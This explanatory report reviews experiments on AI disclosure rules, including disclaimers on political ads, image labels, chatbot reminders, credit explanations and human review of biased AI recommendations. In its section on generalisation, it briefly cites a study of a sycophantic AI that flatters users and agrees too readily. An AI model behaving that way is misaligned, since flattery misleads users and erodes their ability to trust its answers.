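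The disclaimers made participants find the candidates who ran the ads less trustworthy and less appealing, and participants said they would be more likely to flag or report the ad. But ratings fell only for candidates of the participants' own party and candidates with no clear party, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Brennen's explanation is that people already rated the other party's candidates so low that a disclaimer could hardly lower them further. He added that political ads rarely change which candidate people vote for but can raise money and turnout among supporters, so the disclaimers hurt candidates among the people their ads are most likely to influence.

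The attack ads produced another result the team had not predicted. Participants rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ads had no disclaimer. Adding one significantly lowered ratings of the attacker but did not change ratings of the target.

Lawmakers who want to deter deceptive ads should welcome that result, since the deception hurts the sponsor. The result is less useful to those who want to protect the person depicted. Michigan's label states outright that the events did not happen, but the target's standing did not improve. However, as Brennen described the design, every participant saw the ads, so it is unclear whether the attack had damaged the target at all. A group that rated the two candidates without watching an ad would have shown whether it had.

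Brennen called the effects "pretty small", partly because many viewers did not notice the disclaimer. As many as 37% of participants did not recall any wording about AI, according to Engadget. Some of them may have read the disclaimer, since Michigan's text never mentions AI.

A thousand people is also a modest sample for detecting small effects. If they split evenly among the three versions, about 330 people saw each one, and the difference between two versions on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points. Each person rated two ads, which helps somewhat, but the comparisons by party use smaller groups. The evidence for a penalty to the sponsor is therefore stronger than the evidence about which party's candidates suffered.

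The participants gave the least support to requiring disclaimers only for deceptive uses of AI, the approach most states had taken. Members of both parties preferred a disclaimer whenever a campaign used AI, even for harmless purposes, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

Such a broad rule has a drawback that the participants may not have considered. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral candidate. Both had the same script, but only one used AI, to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with and without the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Approval dropped sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad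 made without AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

The design varied the disclaimer and the AI content separately, so the penalty must come from the disclaimer and not from anything odd about the AI footage. Viewers paid more attention when the disclaimer appeared, and then judged the message more harshly. The disclaimer lowered trust when it was in larger type, and many viewers missed it in smaller type. Political consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers are unfair, and the article gives no sample size or figures. But the NYU team had no such interest and also found that disclaimers hurt the sponsor.

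If a disclaimer reduces a campaign's support, campaigns have a reason to leave it out. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) found that campaigns that used AI content between 2023 and 2025 frequently did not disclose it, although the state laws it examined mostly cover only "materially deceptive" content. Brennen has since argued for rules that apply whatever technology is used. He told NPR's Jackson (2026) that a fake made with Photoshop or an actor deceives people just as much.

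### When viewers read "AI-generated" as "false"

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments, run with 7,579 Americans in late 2023, in which labels seemed to make people doubt fake images. Each person saw one social media post with an image that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the others saw it with one of several labels, some about how the image was made and some about its potential to mislead. After a short unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

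Every label reduced belief. The average drop was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A drop of this size puts the average viewer who saw a label at about the 40th percentile of the unlabeled group.

However, these experiments used only misleading images, so making people more suspicious always counted as an improvement. A label that made viewers doubt every image it was attached to would have scored as well as one that helped them tell true from false. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for research on content that does not mislead.

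In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU the same 24 news-style posts. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI image or a human-made photograph, with six posts for each combination. The control group saw no labels. In a second group, every AI image had the label "AI-Generated". In a third group, the researchers deliberately mislabeled one in three posts. For each post, participants said whether they believed the claim.

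The researchers had written down competing predictions. Labels might make people think harder about every post, think harder only about the labeled ones, or simply treat a label as a sign that the claim was false. The results fit the last prediction best.

Labels raised the chance of correctly judging a false claim with an AI image from 82.1% to 84.9%. But participants in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images (roughly 40%, compared with 45% without labels, based on the coefficients of the study's statistical model). They were also about three points less likely to reject false claims with ordinary photographs, down from roughly 72%. Labels made no detectable difference for true claims with ordinary photographs.

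To measure the overall effect, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated a sensitivity score, which is zero for someone who believes true and false claims equally often and rises with the ability to tell them apart. The average was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels. Given how cautious these participants were, a score of 0.47 corresponds to believing about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and a score of 0.41 to believing about 40% and 25%. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The experiment does provide fairly good evidence that the labels did not improve people's judgment overall.

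Participants knew their task was to identify false claims, which probably made all the groups more suspicious than people scrolling through a feed. The equal mix of four kinds of post was also artificial. The labels would look better in a feed where nearly all the AI images were deceptive, and worse in one full of harmless AI illustrations.

Several things could explain why people treat a label about how a picture was made as a judgment on the news beside it. Users spend a few seconds on each post, and a label is a convenient shortcut. People may also dislike AI and extend the dislike to the claim, or see no good reason for a real news story to come with an artificial picture. In Koltermann's *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (2026), Sandra Höltervennhoff says that labels may trigger a general skepticism that leaves people "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate".

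Other researchers have also found that AI labels make people less likely to believe true material. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on political news posts made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi, whose work Wittenberg and colleagues discuss, found that readers distrusted headlines labeled as AI-generated whether or not the headlines were true. Those readers assumed that AI had made up the whole story.

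Occasionally, AI labels have raised trust. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment in which labels lowered trust in true science posts but raised it in false ones. The suggested explanation is that many people think of machines as neutral and factual, which makes a confident false statement more believable. The article is a popular account, so the finding needs more support. But the car-selling experiment suggests a similar mechanism in a real market, where trust in the AI may explain why its label made shoppers take a car's listed weaknesses more seriously.

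A drafter might have guessed that a label would lower trust, but would have had much more trouble guessing that the same two words would make people distrust a true news post and trust a false science post. A pretest with both true and false items would reveal either problem.

### The implied authenticity effect

Labels can also change how people see unlabeled items. If some images in a feed are labeled "AI-generated", viewers may assume that the rest are real, which is called the implied authenticity effect. Researchers had already found a similar effect with fact-checking labels, which made people trust unlabeled posts more.

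Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for such an effect on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw twelve imitation Instagram posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. The control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, had a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the events in the pictures had taken place.

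The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labeled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabeled images by about a fifth as much. The second effect is hard to measure with 877 people, and the team had planned its sample around much larger effects. But the experiments with 11,044 people also found that labeling only some AI content made the unlabeled content seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found extra belief in false posts with ordinary photographs, which also fits this pattern. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines, so the effect may be stronger for pictures than for text.

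A small spillover can matter because it affects many more posts than the labels do. Suppose a person's feed contains 100 false posts, of which 20 use AI images and 80 use ordinary photographs that are old, cropped or from somewhere else. With no labels, the person believes 40 of the 100. Now suppose that a label cuts the person's chance of believing a post from 40% to 30%, and that the presence of labels raises the chance for every unlabeled post from 40% to 42%.

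| What the platform labels | Labeled false posts believed | Unlabeled false posts believed | Total believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 0 | 40 of 100 | 40.0 |
| Half of the AI images | 3 of 10 | 37.8 of 90 | 40.8 |
| Every AI image | 6 of 20 | 33.6 of 80 | 39.6 |

If the platform labels half of the AI images, the person believes slightly more false posts than without labels, although every label is correct. Even labeling every AI image prevents less than half of one false belief. Under these assumptions, labels lower belief in each labeled false post five times as much as they raise belief in each unlabeled one, so they reduce the total number of false beliefs only if more than a sixth of all the false posts are labeled.

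The balance is worse if the feed also contains 20 true posts with AI images and a label reduces belief in those by ten points too. Perfect labeling would then prevent an average of 0.4 false beliefs per person, but also two true ones.

The conclusion depends on the figures, which are invented apart from the ratio of one to five. If all 100 false posts used AI images and the platform labeled half of them, the total would fall from 40 to 36. The example also assumes that the spillover is the same size however many labels a person sees, which nobody has shown. Extra trust in unlabeled posts would do some good if it led people to believe more of the genuine photographs they saw, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues checked for that and found no difference.

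A regulator can measure all of this in a pretest, but only if the test includes unlabeled fakes and ordinary photographs alongside the labeled images. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant one labeled post, a design that cannot detect the effect, though they raised it as a risk of labeling only part of what is online.

### Arguments that persuade whoever wrote them

People might also want labels because they worry that AI will flood politics with persuasive text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label makes such text less persuasive. In July 2024, the researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it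 was a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and by about as much with an AI label as with no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

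Participants noticed the label, and 94.6% of those told that AI had written the message believed it. They still did not discount the message, because knowing who wrote it gave them no reason to reject its argument. Gallegos and colleagues had chosen topics on which few people hold firm views, so the messages had plenty of room to persuade, and a label could have reduced that effect considerably.

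The label may have favored the AI by describing it as an "expert" model, while the labels that laws require do not praise the author. The messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion, and the researchers think a penalty could appear if AI wrote more personal appeals. Older participants did react worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

These results differ from the finding that labels reduce belief in AI images, probably because images and written arguments persuade in different ways. A picture of a flooded street persuades because viewers take it as a record of something that happened, and an AI label gives them reason to doubt that. An argument for paying student athletes is equally strong whoever wrote it. If this explanation is right, labels should work best against deepfakes and do little against written propaganda.

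Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) studied deepfakes that still influenced viewers after a warning, and *Drowning in AI Slop* cites them among the researchers who question how well labels work. A juror who hears that a recorded confession is fake, for example, may still feel uneasy about the defendant. A pretest therefore has to measure both whether people know that something is false and whether it still affects them.

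### Wording and the purpose of a label

The experiments on images and political ads mostly found that a noticeable AI label lowers trust in the labeled item, and that people often miss an inconspicuous one. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had not noticed it at first. Other results look good or bad depending on the label's purpose.

The label "AI-generated" works best for telling people how something was made. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, participants said it helped them understand how the image was made much more than "False" or "Misleading" did. The NYU researchers asked participants which technology had probably produced the political ad. People tended to assume AI only when the disclaimer named it. Those who had seen Michigan's disclaimer, or none, usually answered video editing.

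Stronger words seem to work better at stopping people from believing false images. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, although the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance. The German experiment does not fully fit this pattern, since both of its labels lowered perceived authenticity.

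The gap between labels in the American experiments was wider for sharing. "AI-Generated" had almost no effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post, while the three labels that did not mention AI made them less willing to share it. "AI-Generated" would therefore suit a platform that wants to inform users without discouraging them from posting harmless AI art, but an election official trying to slow the spread of a fake video would want a different label.

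Advertisers want to disclose AI without losing customers. An industry test of video commercials reported in TV Technology's *Study* found that labels did not hurt the ads' performance, while the political consultants found that a disclaimer damaged an ad's message. The difference is plausible because commercials, unlike political ads, don't ask viewers to trust a candidate. However, both groups reported the result that suited their members.

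In the commercials, showing a text disclaimer for the first three seconds raised awareness that AI had made the content by 28%, and showing it throughout raised awareness by 36%. An icon was the most popular option, preferred by 42% of respondents, but it was the least effective at making people aware of the AI. The European Commission's own tests had similarly favored icons with text.

The popularity of labels may still matter if the law's purpose is to respect what people want to know. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real social media, and 13.5% were against them. Lawmakers could reasonably decide that people are entitled to know where an image came from even if knowing does not improve their judgment. The experiment would then be no reason to drop the rule, but lawmakers should stop describing the label as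 a defense against misinformation.

In their second experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues tested a label that combined both messages, stating that an image was generated using AI and could mislead people. It had the largest effect on belief of any label they tested, 0.34 standard deviations. Such a label is much harder to apply correctly than one that only discloses the use of AI. A platform can sometimes learn from a file's data that AI made an image, but someone has to check the facts before the platform can warn people that the image is misleading.

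## What experiments found about chatbot notices, explanations and human review

Researchers have tested AI labels on images and text many times, but they have run far fewer experiments on reminders that a chatbot is not human, explanations of automated decisions, or review by a person. Lawmakers adopted these three requirements largely on intuition, assuming that reminders would help users keep some distance from a chatbot, that explanations would help rejected applicants notice wrong decisions, and that human reviewers would correct biased recommendations.

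### Reminders and lonely users

In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that the chatbot reminders New York and California require may not work and could do harm, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know that their companion is not human and become attached anyway, so they would learn nothing new from a reminder.

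Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might even strengthen their attachment to it. People confide in chatbots partly because they believe a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer to the listener. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, that reminders could therefore also lead users to reveal more private information, although companion platforms don't have a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality.

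The two researchers also worry that reminders could distress some users who take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. Laestadius thinks a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone, and both warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They expect less harm in lighter conversations and want research on when companies should send reminders.

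This argument combines findings about attachment and confiding. It isn't based on a trial that gave reminders to only some users, and Campos-Castillo says such research is urgently needed. A few experiments are relevant to parts of the argument.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Before the chat, one group saw an AI label, another saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of the control group said they had talked with an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of the other two groups. The label would have passed a test of whether people noticed it, since 97.8% of the label group remembered it, but hardly anyone had needed it. People might not have guessed that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Only 79.1% remembered the disclosure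 of that intent, yet it made the chatbot less persuasive.

Study participants may be more alert than customers who open a chat window on a bank's website, so fewer customers may realize they are talking to a chatbot. But where 98% of users already know, a notice can inform at most the other 2%. Reliably detecting a rise from 98% to 99% would take about 2,300 people per group.

*CompanionSim* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether people keep their distance from a chatbot, which they may not do even when they know it is an AI. Participants in the United States rated chatbots in synthetic conversations for likability, humanlikeness, cognitive trust (confidence that the chatbot is competent) and affective trust (a feeling of emotional safety with it). When the chatbot drew attention to being an AI, people liked it less and had less cognitive trust in it. The results show no similar drop in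 affective trust, the rating closest to what reminder laws are meant to change. The participants were also rating conversations written for a study, not a companion they had confided in over time.

Supporters of reminders can cite evidence of a harm to prevent. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier, even if they feel better about the conversation itself. The experiment did not test reminders, but it shows that researchers can track loneliness in a large group over several weeks.

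Supporters also dispute how much users know. Researchers quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) said some users don't realize that chatbots are not real, and that reminders within the chat could help. An opinion article in Undark (2025) called for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations instead of a single disclosure. It also proposed that chatbots direct users to human support at signs of despair or self-harm, so the reminder would not be their only protection.

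The finding that users know they are talking to a chatbot does not refute Bores's defense of New York's law, because that defense does not depend on reminders telling them anything new. A reminder during a late-night conversation may still affect users who already know. Only an experiment with reminders can show whether it does, and whether the pause it causes is healthy or painful.

### What a test could ethically measure

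Such an experiment should separate the interruption from the message. One group of users could see nothing, another could see a neutral prompt noting that they have been chatting for three hours and suggesting a break, and a third could see the reminder that their companion is not human. If the neutral prompt ended as many sessions as the reminder and upset fewer people, lawmakers could require the prompt instead. A fourth group could see the other statement that New York requires, that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". A lonely user might well doubt that statement while knowing that the companion is software.

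Researchers could ethically measure short-term reactions among adults who already use companion chatbots: their mood just after the message, whether they keep talking, how much they confide, and how lonely they feel over the following weeks. Recruiting existing users avoids a problem raised in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, which is that people given a chatbot subscription for a study may form a real attachment and grieve when the study ends. The risk is real because researchers already run randomized trials of companion chatbots, such as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

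The researchers would also need to exclude anyone in crisis, offer crisis support in every arm, and have a clinician who can stop an arm if people's mood worsens. Excluding people in crisis limits what the test can show, since they are the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

A test of ordinary size also cannot rule out rare but severe reactions. Even if none of 300 participants reacts badly, the true rate could be about 1 in 100, because at that rate a test of 300 people has a roughly 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including no one who reacts badly. A pretest can find common distress and help choose between wordings, but regulators would have to watch for rare harms after the rule takes effect. In New York, where users are now entitled to a reminder, a company could still compare two wordings, or two times to show the reminder, if both comply with the law.

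### Explanations of credit decisions

In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether explanations help people catch a lender's mistakes. They recruited 8,860 British adults online and asked them to imagine being the applicant in five credit applications. They warned participants that the lender's algorithm could make errors, then asked them to accept or challenge each decision and paid them for correct answers.

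The researchers built a simple algorithm from real credit files to predict whether a person would miss a payment within a year. Of the five applicants, it correctly accepted one, correctly rejected one and wrongly rejected three. One of the wrong rejections relied on false data, a debt-collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, past debt collections alone outweighed everything in the applicant's favor, including an income of £180,000 and low use of available credit. In the third, the algorithm did not use relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

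Each participant saw one of four explanations, chosen at random. The control version listed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants, but not how the algorithm used any of it. Another version listed only the factors the algorithm had considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. A third combined the two. The most detailed version added the exact rule, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

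| | All available data (control) | Factors considered | Combination | Combination plus exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the rejection based on false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the rejection based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the rejection that ignored relevant factors | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Correct over all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
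| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

More information about how the algorithm worked made people little or no better at finding false data and much worse at finding bad reasoning. Adding the exact rule did the most harm. With the rule included, 59% of people challenged the rejection that was based on one factor, compared with 71% without it. The two versions were otherwise identical, so Belton and colleagues can attribute the drop to the rule. People accepted the two correct decisions more than 90% of the time whichever explanation they saw.

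Belton and colleagues suggest that people who could see the algorithm's logic checked whether the lender had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense. False data may have been easier to spot in the shorter lists because there was less to read. The experiment tested neither explanation, but the drop caused by adding the rule fits the first one well.

The best version depends on how often real lenders make each kind of mistake, which a regulator would need to know before using these results to choose an explanation. Compared with the control version, the list of factors gained two points on false data and lost an average of 8.5 points on the two errors of reasoning. If those two errors are equally common, the list catches more errors overall only when false data cause more than about four in five of all wrong rejections.

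A pretest that measured comprehension or opinions would have led to choosing the worse explanation. When asked which factor mattered most, 67% of the control group answered correctly, compared with 83% to 85% of the other groups. This question is close to asking rejected applicants what counted against them, which seems a sensible test of an explanation. People who saw more about the logic were also more likely to call the information sufficient. In the bank-notice experiment, opinions had failed to distinguish good notices from bad ones, but here both opinions and the comprehension question favored explanations that left people less able to protect themselves.

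However, catching errors is only one purpose of an explanation. A person who learns that a debt-collection account caused the rejection can try to settle the debt before applying again, and the detailed versions may be better for that. Belton and colleagues did not measure this. They also had no group without an explanation, because they thought that asking people to judge a decision with no information about it would reveal little. The experiment therefore does not show that people would be better off with no explanation. Real applicants would know their own finances and care more about the result, so they might find false data more easily than these participants did.

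### Human reviewers and a biased adviser

People turned down by an algorithm may never see a reason to complain, so the EU's AI Act also relies on people inside the organization that uses it. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and decide not to use them.

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the people they chose did well.

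One group of professionals had no help. A second had recommendations from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality and gave better grades to men and Germans. A third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that considered neither. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favored women and Germans. With the generic AI, they favored men and chose Italians less often. Italian professionals, who had not been biased against Italian applicants without AI, shifted more than German ones. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not change the German professionals' bias against Italians. The professionals followed both AIs equally, although the researchers had expected them to follow the fair one more often. Those who had the generic AI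 also rated it as no less fair than those who had the fair AI rated theirs.

They did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. This cost them money. Unaided bankers who lent 100 points got back an average of 109, no better than picking borrowers at random. Bankers with the generic AI got back 110, but would have got 120 if they had always followed it. The professionals therefore lost most of the benefit of the AI's accuracy but still picked up some of its bias.

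Interviews with 13 of the professionals offer a possible reason. They tended to put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also believed they were better than an AI at judging individual cases, although the experiment gave little support for that. How much people said they relied on the AI had no relation to how often they followed it, so self-reports did not help identify good reviewers either.

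The Commission's EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Measuring what review adds requires comparing decisions by the AI alone with decisions by the AI and a reviewer, but the experiment's three groups compared people with and without an AI. The professionals followed the generic AI only loosely, so they probably reduced the effect of its bias, though they did not remove it.

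The participants also had no training, no feedback and no duty to prevent discrimination. The generic AI was the more accurate one, so the payments rewarded people for following it. An employer who is liable for discrimination might get better results from trained reviewers. But many employers also reward staff for performance, and Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that 94% of the participants had a university education and 55% often used decision-support software.

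People followed a biased AI more readily in a University of Washington experiment than the European professionals did. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without help and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names or affiliations signaled their race. Participants' choices came to mirror the AI's bias. A recommendation can settle the choice between equally good candidates, but the European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, income, education and interview scores, and they had their own views on what mattered.

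### Green's proposal

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requirements for human oversight create a false sense of security, encourage agencies to adopt algorithms they might otherwise distrust, and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision at all, and present empirical evidence that the kind of oversight it plans works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could use the algorithm only with approval.

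In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) proposed that the AI Act rely on human monitors only where they are effective, and acknowledge that people often struggle to judge an algorithm's recommendations. An article in The Parliament Magazine objected that the Act assumes that people can oversee AI systems effectively.

To produce the evidence Green calls for, an agency could give its reviewers cases with known answers and count both the wrong recommendations they correct and the right ones they reverse. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 100 wrong. The reviewers correct half of those mistakes but also reverse 10% of the 900 correct recommendations. Fifty of the original errors remain and the reviewers add 90 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 140. At that rate of correction, review reduces errors only if the reviewers reverse fewer than about 5.6%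 of the correct recommendations. An agency worried about discrimination would also have to count the errors separately for each group of applicants.

Meeting Green's requirement would be slow, and evidence about one agency's reviewers might not apply to another's, or to the next version of the same software. The requirement could also keep an agency from using an algorithm that is better than its staff. But that agency could defend the algorithm by citing the algorithm's record. Green's proposal would stop the agency from justifying the algorithm by pointing to a human reviewer who rarely catches mistakes.

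### What the rules assumed people lacked

These rules give people what lawmakers thought they lacked: a fact about the chatbot, the reasons for a decision, or the power to override one. In the experiments, nearly all the chatbot users already knew what the notice told them, and many people who were given reasons or the power to override did not use them as lawmakers expected. The professionals followed the biased AI as often as others followed the fair one, even though they had been explicitly warned about discrimination.

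Human review differs from chatbot notices and explanations because it depends on the reviewer's behavior rather than that of the people it is meant to protect. A job applicant can't see whether the reviewer thought about the recommendation or clicked past it. The applicant's remaining legal protection is the right to challenge the decision with the help of an explanation. But the British experiment suggests that the applicant, too, may miss a fault in the algorithm's reasoning, especially after reading exactly how the algorithm works.

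## Do the results hold outside the experiment?

An experiment measures how one version of a notice affects the participants during the study. A law then requires companies to show the notice to everyone for years. Supporters and critics of pretests disagree most about how much of the measured effect remains once the law applies. That depends on the people, setting, time, version of the notice and scale.

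Researchers often test AI labels on opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among those volunteers, but other people may react differently. Suppose a chatbot notice raises understanding by eight points among people who spend much of the day online and by two points among everyone else. If nine in ten panel members but only half of a bank's customers are heavy internet users, understanding will rise by 7.4 points in the panel but by only 5 among the customers. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment on a probability sample of UK adults, in which chance decides whom the researchers approach. People thought a text less accurate when it had an AI label, as in several opt-in experiments. The result therefore seems to hold for British adults. It may not hold elsewhere, because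 comfort with AI-written content varies between countries, according to *The paradox of AI content labeling*.

Results can also depend on what else is on the screen and what people expect to find there. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Participants trusted a profile less when told that AI had written it, but only if they believed the set contained both human and AI profiles. An AI label that affects trust in a mixed feed may have little effect on a site where people assume that AI wrote everything.

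An effect can shrink over time even if nothing else changes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that talking to an AI immediately shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the effect was 1.9 points. These participants had only one conversation, whereas users see a mandated notice repeatedly. Repetition might renew the notice's effect or lead them to ignore it.

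A result for one version of a label may not apply to another. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people on a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters users and agrees too readily. Labels that warned about the flattery lowered people's ratings of the system's objectivity, but a label that only disclosed that it was AI did not significantly change what people thought of it. A regulator who tested only the warning would therefore learn little about the effects of requiring the disclosure.

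*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* notes that researchers can label every AI image in an experiment, but platforms cannot. A platform's incomplete labeling could therefore produce a larger implied authenticity effect than the experiment did.

### Why published effects exceed those of nudge units

Skeptics often point to *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), which compared 26 trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two US nudge units, one working with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. The trials tested reminders, simpler letters and similar small changes, such as a postcard encouraging people to fix up their homes. In the journal trials, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged rose by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the nudge units' trials, which covered more than 23 million people, the average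 rise was 1.4 points.

The nudge units tested different nudges from the academics, on different topics and mostly by letter or email, while the academics more often used personal contact. The difference in their results therefore doesn't show that five-sixths of an effect disappears between the laboratory and the real world.

Much of the gap comes from selective publication, in which researchers and journals favor trials that found an effect. The typical arm had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the nudge units' trials. A trial with 484 people per arm could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. If every nudge truly raised the outcome by 1.4 points, a trial that small would reach statistical significance only when chance pushed its result above about 4.4 points. If journals published only the significant successes, every published effect would be at least three times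 the true effect, even if no researcher had made a mistake.

The journal trials show signs of selective publication. DellaVigna and Linos found over four times as many papers whose strongest result fell just above the significance threshold as just below it. The nudge units kept records of every trial, and their results showed no such jump. In the version published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap between the two averages, or about 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication, made worse by small samples. They attributed most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

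Regulators can avoid the largest cause of this gap by preregistering a pretest and publishing the result whatever it is. If they instead choose a notice because it worked in published studies, they should expect a smaller effect than those studies reported. An average rise of 1.4 points can still be worthwhile, since changing the wording of a letter costs almost nothing.

*Scaling Nudges* (2025) considers other reasons for small effects at scale. One is substitution, in which people do more of what the nudge encourages but less of something else that served the same purpose. A trial by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, shows how substitution can undo an apparently successful nudge.

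### The payment screen that changed choices but not debt

About a quarter of British credit card payments are at or near the minimum the lender requires. At that rate, a debt of £1,000 takes 18 years and 9 months to repay, according to *Helping credit card users repay their debt* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2018). FCA researchers suspected that people pay so little partly because lenders show them the minimum as an option.

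*The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which covered 40,708 cardholders who had just opened an account. The lender's normal screen for setting up automatic monthly payments let people choose the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance. A random half of the cardholders saw a screen without the minimum option, though they could still pay very little by choosing a low fixed amount.

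Only 9.6% of people who saw the new screen set up automatic minimum payments, compared with 36.9% of those who saw the normal screen. After six months, people who had seen the new screen were seven percentage points less likely to pay exactly the minimum. From the choices people made on the screen alone, the researchers would have estimated that the change cut debt by about 4.5%, but the lender's records showed no significant fall in debt.

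Guttman-Kenney and colleagues found three reasons:

- Many people chose a fixed amount barely above the minimum, and the minimum caught up as their balances grew.
- Some people set up no automatic payment at all, so they missed more payments.
- People who paid more automatically paid less by hand. Among those with automatic payments, the automatic part rose by £62 over seven monthly statements and the manual part fell by £57. These figures are only suggestive, because the new screen also changed who had an automatic payment.

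The researchers think the underlying problem was a lack of cash to repay the debt, which a different screen could not fix. They had bank records for 3,753 of the cardholders, and half of these people had run their accounts down to almost nothing at some point in the three months before they opened the card.

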